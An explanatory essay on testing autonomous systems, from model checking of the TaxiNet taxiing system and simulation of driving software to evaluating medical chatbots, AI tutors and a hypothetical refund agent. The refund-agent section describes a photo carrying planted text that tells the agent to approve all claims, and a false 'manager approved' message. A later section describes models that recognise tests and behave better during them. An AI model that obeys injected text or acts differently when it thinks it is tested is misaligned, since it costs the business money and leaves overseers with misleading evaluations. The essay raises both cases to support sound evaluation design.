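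*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations in which a car followed another vehicle while the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection varied. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. Repeated errors can also create a new kind of mistake. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of software that misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several frames in a row, so it miscalculates the vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it.

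### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking can be used to calculate the combined effect of such errors. The engineers describe the whole loop as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another that depend only on the present state. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a state the engineers have marked as a failure.

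Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways became a standard test case for this method. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle from a camera image, and a controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) examined how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway by getting more than 8 metres from the centreline, or to turn by more than 35 degrees.

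Modelling the camera, the light and a 24-layer network in detail would have been hopeless, so the team replaced them all with a confusion matrix. This is a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state, and developers routinely make one anyway. The team divided positions into five classes and headings into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, the counts give these probabilities:

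| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

Readers can work through the first few steps by hand using the published tables. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. Combining the probabilities for position and heading with the controller's rules gives a 61% probability that it goes straight on, 27% that it turns right and 12% that it turns left. Right turns are common because TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, and the controller turns right to correct it.

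An aircraft that has turned right by mistake is to the right of the line and heading right. In 76% of cases the controller turns it back. But the network recognises a rightward heading only about half the time, and in 3.7% of cases the controller turns the aircraft right again, taking it past the 35-degree limit. So the probability of failure after two decisions is about 0.27 · 0.037, or 1%. After three decisions it is 2.6%, which includes the first cases of aircraft leaving the taxiway.

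TaxiNet gets the position right in 84% of images taken near the centreline, 66% of those taken to the right of it and 36% of those taken at the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues think accuracy falls away from the centreline because the developers trained the network mainly on images from aircraft that were following the line. Each mistake can move the aircraft to a place where the next mistake is more likely. An assessor can't tell this from the overall accuracy of 62% for position and 70% for heading, nor that most errors are harmless because the next image leads to a correction.

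For longer journeys, the model checker repeats one rule. If P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, the probability of failing within n steps is

Fₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · Fₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states, and F is 1 for a failed state and 0 for any other state with no steps left. PRISM, a widely used model checker, did this for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. It took far more computing to allow for the limited number of images by calculating a confidence interval, and the team could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

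The team also tested a guard that rejects an image if the activity inside the network matches patterns associated with large errors. It rejected 18% of the images, and on the rest TaxiNet's accuracy rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading. The calculated risk of failure also fell. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model this is extremely unlikely, because every new image has the same 82% chance of passing, whatever happened to the one before. But if an image is rejected because the sun is shining into the lens, the next one will probably be rejected too, so the system may give up much more often than the model predicts.

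### Light that does not change at every step

The original chain has the same weakness throughout, because it draws a new image at random at every step. It can put the aircraft in darkness at one step and bright sunshine at the next. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the bright images from the dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The team built a chain for each condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray too far during 40 steps:

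| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at every step | Mixed at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the old method, and its result is ten times too high for an airport that only uses the system in bright light and far too low for one that uses it in the dark. Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for journeys whose conditions are unknown in advance. If each stretch of the journey, bright or dark, fails with probability at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a state where the same limit applies to the next stretch, then a journey of k stretches, in any order, fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

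The same team modelled a small racing car that steers by lidar. Its worst-case chance of failure was 6.9% on a track of four right-hand bends and 33.8% on a track of four left-hand bends. They conclude that the car may be acceptable on a clockwise track but needs more work before anyone uses it on an anticlockwise one.

Researchers have since applied model checking to networks that choose actions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) includes a model taxi that must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it has less than four units of fuel. One network chose the best action in 37.9% of states but met this requirement with certainty. After an adjustment, it chose the best action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability zero, presumably because every trip passed through one of the few states in which it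 still chose badly. A further repair, guided by the model checker, solved the problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extends the approach to networks that produce a sequence one piece at a time, where each output becomes part of the next input.

### Simulating the loop and searching for failures

Engineers model a busy roundabout by connecting the driving software to a simulator, because a Markov chain with a few dozen states cannot represent one. The simulator calculates what the car would sense, passes this to the software and moves the car according to the software's commands.

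The simplest approach is to draw random situations at their natural frequencies and count the failures. This gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the simulated world, but it's slow. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 707.2 million simulations of one junction scenario in a simple simulator, which produced 1,028 failures, or 1.45 per million. Simulating that scenario and three others took three weeks on a computer cluster. If there are no failures in n independent runs, testers can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

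Importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases more often and gives each a smaller weight, is faster. In a closed loop, the weight has to cover every step at which the testers changed the odds. If P(x) is the natural probability of a whole run x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · A(xᵢ)

where A is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a driver runs a red light once in 10,000 times on real roads and once in ten times in the test. A crash that follows then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the same run also includes a sudden lane change that the testers made 50 times more frequent, the crash counts as one 50,000th.

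*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. The simulated drivers behave like people in recorded traffic and sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, as human drivers do. At each moment, the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely without changing how the others behave.

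The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The team simulated about 3,500 laps of a test track in Michigan with traffic lights and roundabouts, which took 936 hours. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. They gave the software the exact positions of all other road users instead of camera images, so the estimate covers only its driving decisions. If the software had to detect other road users itself, the rate could well be higher.

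The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one roundabout the car got stuck, but only if another vehicle entered at a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. At a junction, the car stopped at a green light because its software predicted that a vehicle on the cross street would drive through a red one. The prediction did not take traffic lights into account.

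Falsification searches for failures without trying to preserve how often they would naturally occur. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on commercial software for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and a search program adds errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. No collisions occurred in 2,000 runs with random errors, which supports a claim that the collision rate is below about 0.15% for this scenario and level of error.

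The team then used two search methods. In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error which sequences of errors lead to a crash, and earns more reward for more likely errors. This method produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and resulted from more likely errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The team attributes the other five to the planning software.

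The figures of 94.6% and 3.1% measure how well the searches find crashes, not how often the truck crashes in cut-ins. A falsification result supports the claim that a failure is possible and gives engineers a specific failure to fix. An unsuccessful search is very weak evidence that the system is safe, because it may have covered the wrong scenarios. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. The number of failures found can also mislead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example in which 48 test scenarios came from four logically equivalent cases and differed only in objects that did not affect the driving.

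Subset simulation lies between falsification and random sampling. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the gap to the next vehicle may shrink below five metres in 1% of runs, below two metres in 1% of those runs, and to zero in 1% of that smaller group. Testers can estimate each probability from a few thousand runs, and multiplying the three gives one collision in a million runs. Industry testers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use such techniques, but that the techniques work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

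### Scoring a detector by its effect on driving

Closed-loop tests are expensive, so developers would like to know from recorded images alone which detector will make the car drive better. Standard accuracy scores are a poor guide because they treat all errors equally, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Missing a parked car across the street counts as much as missing a child in the lane. For *SToRe3D* (2026), researchers marked the road users that could come close to the car's future path, and found that only about 10% of road users, or three per frame, qualified.

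Scoring detectors only on the road users that matter to the car's plan can reverse their ranking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 road users matter. Detector A misses 40 of the 1,000, including ten that matter. Detector B misses 50, including two that matter. A has the better standard score, 96% against 95%, but B finds 98% of the road users that matter and A finds only 90%.

Researchers have proposed several ways to weight errors. The effort-based metrics estimate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a missed object, they use the peak braking the car would need once it noticed the object. For a false alarm, they add up the unnecessary braking over time. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a single score that combines the quality of a detection, the object's relevance to a possible collision and the time the detection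 takes.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measured how better detection affects driving decisions. Three replacement detectors found 54–56% of objects, compared with 50% for the original. In 41–44% of the frames where a replacement changed the car's braking, it made the braking worse. In another experiment, doubling the image resolution, which normally helps a detector find more objects, affected the planned drive in 1,004 of 12,146 situations and lowered the overall driving score in 62% of those.

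Almost all of those 1,004 situations differed in how much progress the car made. In the 110 where the collision score changed, higher resolution made it worse in only 43%, and the sample is too small to rule out an even split. Which detector ranks higher may therefore depend on whether the developer cares more about progress or collisions. The counts also don't measure how much better or worse each situation became. These scores can help developers choose which detectors to test, but a score based on one planner's path may not suit another planner, and none of the scores includes the car's later corrections.

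### Cost, explanation and claims

The methods differ in what they cost, what they help engineers understand and what they allow an assessor to claim:

| Method | Main cost | What it explains | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Experts and experiments to fill the tables | Which conditions cause misses, and the likely cause of a decline | A miss rate for a given mix of conditions |
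| Probabilistic model checking | Labelled images for every state | Which sequences of states lead to failure | The exact failure probability of the model |
| Random simulation | Up to hundreds of millions of runs | The failures that happened to occur | A failure rate in the simulated world |
| Importance sampling | Fewer runs, plus the probability of every changed event | Failures that people or software are likely to cause | The same rate, if those probabilities are right |
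| Falsification | Often a few hundred runs | Patterns that lead to a failure | That a failure is possible |

Model checking is the only one of these methods that covers every path through the feedback loop, including paths too rare to appear in a billion simulations. It does this by reducing the environment to a small number of states. The TaxiNet model, for example, has five positions, three headings and no other aircraft. The model also does not show why TaxiNet tends to mistake a straight heading for a left one, whereas a Bayesian network with variables for light and camera position might.

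Engineers can combine Bayesian networks, Markov chains and falsification searches. They can repeat a Bayesian network's variables for each moment in time and draw arrows from one moment to the next. A Markov chain is a simple special case of the resulting model. The network can also supply the chain's probabilities for fog, dusk or a scratched lens, including those that determine how long missed detections last in each condition. A falsification search can then look for failures that the chain is too simple to represent.

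### Where closed-loop models break

Model checking requires engineers to divide a continuous world into classes, and a class that is too wide hides differences within it. Cleaveland and colleagues studied this with an emergency braking system and an artificial detector whose true behaviour they knew. The detector had a 62% chance of detecting an obstacle at 30 metres and a 38% chance at 40 metres. A model that treats this range as one class might use the average of about 50%, which is too low at 30 metres and too high at 40. Narrower classes reduce the problem, but each contains fewer images, so the estimated probabilities are less certain.

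Their solution is to give each class a range of probabilities. They start with a confidence interval for the measured detection rate and widen it by the amount they estimate the rate to vary within the class. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop that these ranges allow. In tests starting at 50 metres and 20 metres per second, the resulting range always included the true figure, whatever the width of the classes. Without the widening, it included the true figure only when the classes were very narrow. The widening makes the result less precise, and the guarantee still depends on the estimate of how much detection varies within a class. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps more detail by replacing the camera with a learned world model.

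Other road users are harder to model because they react. Liu and colleagues also gave driving systems short tests of single skills. In the cut-in test, the other driver keeps a constant speed whatever the automated car does. Autoware passed this test without a collision but overreacted in 81% of cases. On a real road, a driver behind might run into a car that brakes so hard. In the longer laps, the other vehicles respond to the automated car, but only as people respond to human drivers, so the simulation has the same limitation as traffic recordings made before the automated car existed.

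The easiest problem to overlook is that the images used to estimate the probabilities may not match the situations in which the model applies them. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft always arrives at the far right of the taxiway while heading right, but the probabilities for that position come from 629 images taken there with any heading. If TaxiNet's position estimates are least accurate when the aircraft points towards the edge, the model underestimates the risk of error just before the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that they treated position and heading separately for simplicity, and that a joint table would be more precise.

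The same can happen with cars. Human drivers usually brake early for pedestrians, so recordings of their driving contain very few images of a person five metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h. A car that detects people late will produce such images, and nobody will have measured how well its detector handles them.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build a model with ranges of probabilities, collect new data where the system will operate, and calculate how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the model's ranges. The result is a two-part claim, for example that the system fails in at most 2% of runs, with 95% confidence that this limit applies in the new place. If the new place is very different, the confidence falls and the assessor knows not to rely on the 2% limit.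 The new data should come from runs in which the system itself is in control. After each change to the detector or the controller, the system will get into different situations, so the engineers may have to measure again.

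## Judging language models and agents that serve many purposes

An assessor of the braking car can at least say what the car is for and where it will drive. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, has no single purpose and no ODD. People use the same model to plan a wedding, write software and decide whether a chest pain needs an ambulance. An assessor therefore cannot judge whether the model is fit until someone specifies a use.

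### Naming the use

TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) gives the example of a municipality with a chatbot on its website. A resident asks when the town hall opens. A database without the opening hours would return an error, but a language model may well make some up. How much this matters depends on how the chatbot is set up. The resident wastes a trip if the chatbot can only answer questions, but if it can also edit the town hall's calendar, a similar made-up answer could cancel someone's passport appointment. The municipality therefore has to state who will use the chatbot and for what, which documents and tools it can reach, and what it may do without asking staff.

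Assessors can limit their conclusions in the same way. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions that patients ask about breathing problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of clinically acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. The researchers conclude that the models may help with some low-risk patient education but should not be used alone for decisions about emergencies, medication changes or extra oxygen. They also restrict their findings to the prompts, settings and interfaces they used.

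The provider and the deployer could divide the work of assessment. The provider, which trains the model and can test it on a large scale, would show what the model can do and where it fails. The deployer, which knows its own users, would show that those results apply locally. For the deployer's part, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document called a Validity Case. In it, an institution states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for the claim and the limits within which the claim applies. The institution also commits in advance to what it will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use or reconsidering past decisions.

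Most deployers may lack the means to run their own evaluations. TNO lists several obstacles. A model may give different answers to the same question, several differently worded answers may all be correct, and experts may disagree about which answers are good. Model makers often choose which benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to report, and many benchmarks assume an American context. TNO is developing a toolkit to help organisations evaluate models themselves, which suggests that few can do so unaided.

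For simple uses, the objection is weaker than it looks. The municipality could draw 300 questions at random from last year's emails and have a clerk check the chatbot's answers. If all 300 are right, the municipality can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate on such questions is below about 1%. Other municipalities answer much the same questions and could share the work. Rare questions with serious consequences, such as the deadline for appealing against a benefits decision, would need a separate sample. The clerk would also have to repeat the check whenever the provider changed the model. But finding out whether a hospital's chatbot makes patients healthier takes a trial with thousands of people, which few deployers can run.

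### Users as part of the environment

A chatbot's intended environment is mostly the people who type into it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference its users make.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they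 considered relevant. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between:

| Model | Names a relevant condition when alone | Mentions one to a participant | Picks the right course of action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

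Participants who used a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

The table shows that the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. This was partly because participants left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The larger loss came afterwards, when participants left out of their answers about half of the relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions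 only slightly better than chance.

The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The team also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how hard they found each scenario was unrelated to how hard people found it. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of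 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The participants were not ill, which may have made them less careful than worried patients would be. The scenarios also described common conditions, for which a search engine works well. The team collected the data between August and October 2024, and the three models it tested have since been replaced by much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so a health service can't use the results to predict how people would fare with a chatbot released this autumn. The experiment does show that a model's score without users can be a very poor estimate of its score with them.

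The closest newer evidence concerns the first of the two losses. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. In one version, the users led the conversation. In the others, the chatbot interviewed them, using either the questions medical students learn to ask or questions it chose itself. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. An answer counted as accurate if the diagnosis was among the chatbot's five suggestions.

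This supports the explanation that people don't know which symptoms to mention. It also shows that a few lines of instructions to the same model can recover some of what gets lost. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users did with it, so the study has no bearing on the larger loss that Bean and colleagues found. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes a little closer because it surveyed users. It offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People with the purpose-built version more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But the survey was taken straight after the chat, so it can't show whether their appointments went better. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed research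 on chatbots for the public and found that most studies of people seeking health information assessed the chatbot's answers or asked users for their opinions. Few observed what people did.

A chatbot's advice can also affect people who never use it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly gave patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients brought these views to their appointments. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect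 on those who did was about six times as large, a drop of 27 points in the share of visits that ended with a prescription.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a drug recommendation can lead to a claim for damages and an unnecessary test rarely does. They found no sign of worse health in the following two weeks, but they can't tell how many of the missing prescriptions the patients needed. Even with the effects measured, the chatbot's fitness depends on whose purpose it serves. A health ministry that wants fewer antibiotics prescribed might approve of it, while one short of laboratory staff might not.

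### Two trials of AI tutors

A similar lesson comes from education, where the outcome measures are better. Two trials reported in 2026 gave some students an AI tutor and compared their results with those of students without one. Both measured the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores spread.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. In half the classes, teachers built two lessons a week around Gemini's tutoring feature for eight weeks. They set the learning goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work with the tutor in pairs and then led a class discussion. These classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who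 were already good at mathematics benefited most. If the reported trend is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the learning site Khan Academy during their daily remedial sessions, and could open an AI tutor called Khanmigo with one click. Their gains were small, at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without a tutor. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student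 who wants a tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

The gain from eight weeks of lessons in Sierra Leone was more than three times the gain from a whole school year in Tennessee. Tutors may work when teachers lead and do little when students are left to themselves, but these trials cannot establish that, because they randomised only which classes or grades got a tutor, not how teachers used it. The trials also differed in many other ways. The Tennessee students were all behind in mathematics, while the trial in Sierra Leone drew on ordinary classes. Students without the tutor had less help in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, than in Tennessee, where the control group had small-group teaching and other practice software. The trials used different tutors for different lengths of time. They also used different mathematics tests, so a standard deviation in one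 may not represent the same amount of learning as in the other.

The Sierra Leone trial can't separate Gemini's effect from the effects of pair work, prepared questions and class discussion, because the control classes kept their usual lessons. Google and Fab AI accept this and describe what they tested as an integrated approach in which the teachers were essential. A school that bought Gemini but skipped the lesson planning would have little reason to expect the same gain.

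Oreopoulos and Low cite a controlled comparison, a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students. With unrestricted access to GPT-4, students solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version restricted to giving guidance avoided this harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so nobody could have predicted the difference from its knowledge or benchmark scores.

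### The agent in its environment

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending emails, editing files or moving money. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that assessors should treat it as a combination of four things:

system = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools, handles its passwords and determines when the model needs approval. E is the environment in which the agent's actions take effect. U is the user or institution that gives the agent a goal and the authority to pursue it. A result for one combination does not automatically apply to another. For example, researchers improved a coding agent's performance by giving it better commands for searching and editing files, without changing the model. Zhu and Cai keep the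 people whom the agent affects separate from U, because an agent's mistake can harm someone who never asked it to do anything.

Agents also need to be consistent, and an average success rate hides whether they are. If an agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ, the share of N tasks on which it succeeds k times in a row is, on average,

(1/N) · Σ pᵢᵏ

Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance of success at every task, while the other always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Testers who run each task once can't tell the agents apart. If they run each task eight times, the first agent succeeds every time on only about 43% of the tasks, and the second on 90%. The second agent's owner can find the tasks it fails at and give them to a person, but this wouldn't work for the first agent because it could fail at any task.

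Even a perfect success rate can be misleading. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, point out that two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They want researchers to study agents as biologists study animals, by changing their surroundings and observing how their behaviour changes. In one of their examples, from robotics, a very simple controller that ignores its sensors can do about as well on standard walking tests as controllers trained by trial and error. Adding noise to the sensors reveals the difference, because the trained controllers stumble while the simple one keeps walking.

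### A worked example: an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. That goal is too vague to test, so the shop first writes down the outcomes it requires: customers owed money under its policy get it within two days, nobody is paid twice, and nobody gets more than €100 without staff approval. The first requirement protects customers, who did not choose the agent and would suffer if it saved the shop money by rejecting valid claims.

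The shop then describes the environment. The shop receives 10,000 requests a month, 95% of them honest. Some customers are angry, some write in a second language and a few lie. The order database can be an hour out of date, and the payment system occasionally pays a refund without confirming it. The designers probably assumed that an unconfirmed refund had not been paid. If their specification requires the agent to try again when no confirmation arrives, an agent that follows it exactly will sometimes pay twice.

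Given these figures, an agent that approved every request without checking would be right 95% of the time, so the shop can't rely on a simple accuracy score. To find out whether the agent checks requests, the testers start with one ordinary case and change its context. In the original case, a customer sends a photo of a lamp that arrived broken and asks for €40 back.

| Change to the case | What the agent should do |
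|---|---|
| The customer is rude or writes poor English | Refund €40, as before |
| The shop refunded this order yesterday | Explain this and pay nothing |
| The payment system does not confirm the refund | Check whether the money went out before trying again |
| The lamp cost €400 | Pass the case to staff |
| The lamp cost €400 and the customer writes that a manager has approved the refund | Pass the case to staff |
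| The photo contains text telling the agent to approve all claims | Disregard the text and judge the damage |

The agent's decision should take yesterday's refund into account but not the customer's tone, so an agent that always pays fails the test, as does one that reacts to every change. The testers also combine the changes, because an agent that rejects a false approval in a polite message may accept it in an angry one. Six changes that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, so running each combination ten times on 50 starting cases takes 32,000 runs. That many runs would not be feasible with cars and pedestrians, but software can do them in a copy of the shop's systems.

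The shop turns the results into a forecast by weighting each condition by its frequency, as engineers do for driving scenarios. This works for lost confirmations but not for lies, because how often people lie to the agent depends on how often it was fooled the month before. Suppose 50 customers a month falsely claim that a manager approved a €400 refund, and the agent grants 30% of these requests. The shop loses €6,000 a month. If someone then describes the trick on social media and 2,000 people try it, the loss is €240,000. Instead of relying on past frequencies, the shop should have the payment system refuse any refund above €100 without a code from staff. This limit is the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the shop can verify it completely without understanding the model.

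### Whether a test measures what it claims to

The agent that approves everything gets 95% on a test of "refund decisions" although it makes no decisions. Researchers call this a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish it from external validity, the degree to which a result carries over to other people, places and times. A fitness claim needs both. A test of hospital patients' questions in English may measure medical advice well and still be a poor guide to a clinic whose patients write in Tamil. A licensing exam in Tamil would match the clinic's language but be a poor measure of medical advice.

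*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) applies this to medical benchmarks. A benchmark question presents the patient's age, symptoms and test results in a tidy paragraph, which somebody had to produce by talking to the patient. In a classic study, doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. A benchmark that supplies the history therefore leaves much of a doctor's work untested. The score is a valid measure of reasoning about a prepared case, and is misleading only when used as evidence that the model can hold a consultation.

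A single benchmark can sometimes measure the two abilities separately. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can assess reports of patient safety incidents under a given policy. Some leading open models gave the right verdict in roughly 75 to 90% of cases, but their scores for noticing that a report lacked necessary information fell as low as 36.5%. Hospital incident reports are often incomplete, so noticing missing information may matter more to a hospital than giving the right verdict.

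Testers can damage construct validity themselves. If they write all the false refund claims in a hurry and copy the honest ones from real emails, the agent may pass by telling invented text from real text. That ability won't help it detect false claims in the shop, where real customers write both kinds.

### Models that recognise a test

The problem gets worse if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and fully cut their pollution only during those tests. A language model could learn such behaviour without anyone programming it, because its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests and developers reward it for good behaviour in situations that resemble them.

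Test cases are often recognisable by details such as customers called John Doe, empty inboxes or temptations that are too convenient. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models may well have caught up with people.

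Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. If it does not, the error can be large. Suppose the refund agent would pay 2% of false claims in the shop but recognises 80% of the test cases and pays none of those. The testers measure

(1 − 0.80) · 2% = 0.4%

and underestimate the losses by a factor of five. Running ten times as many test cases would only make them more confident of the wrong figure. The error can also go the other way. An agent that mistakes a real but unusual request for a test may treat the money as imaginary.

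To check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the shop can prepare each case in two versions, one obviously artificial and one rebuilt from a real request with its typing errors, order history and irrelevant attachments. If the agent's decisions differ, the artificial cases do not show how it will handle real requests. Matching decisions are encouraging but not conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Testers sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. The most important comparison is with the agent's decisions about real customers, which the shop can make only after release.

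### The case for relying on general scores

Many people who choose models for a living would skip the local study and take the strongest model because, in their view, a model that does better on a broad range of hard tests will usually do better at a new task too. They have good evidence. In *PSEBench*, the leading general-purpose models from commercial laboratories gave the best verdicts. Three models with special medical training came last, with verdict accuracies between 45.5% and 61.1%, so general ability mattered more than medical training. The study of breathing problems supports the same view, as GPT-5.5, the strongest of its three models, also gave the most consistent answers and the best judgements of urgency.

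Local studies are also slow. Bean and colleagues published their results about 16 months after they finished collecting data, by which time few people still used the models. If a buyer waits for a trial of the current model, newer models may have replaced it by the time the results appear, whereas benchmark scores are available on the day of release.

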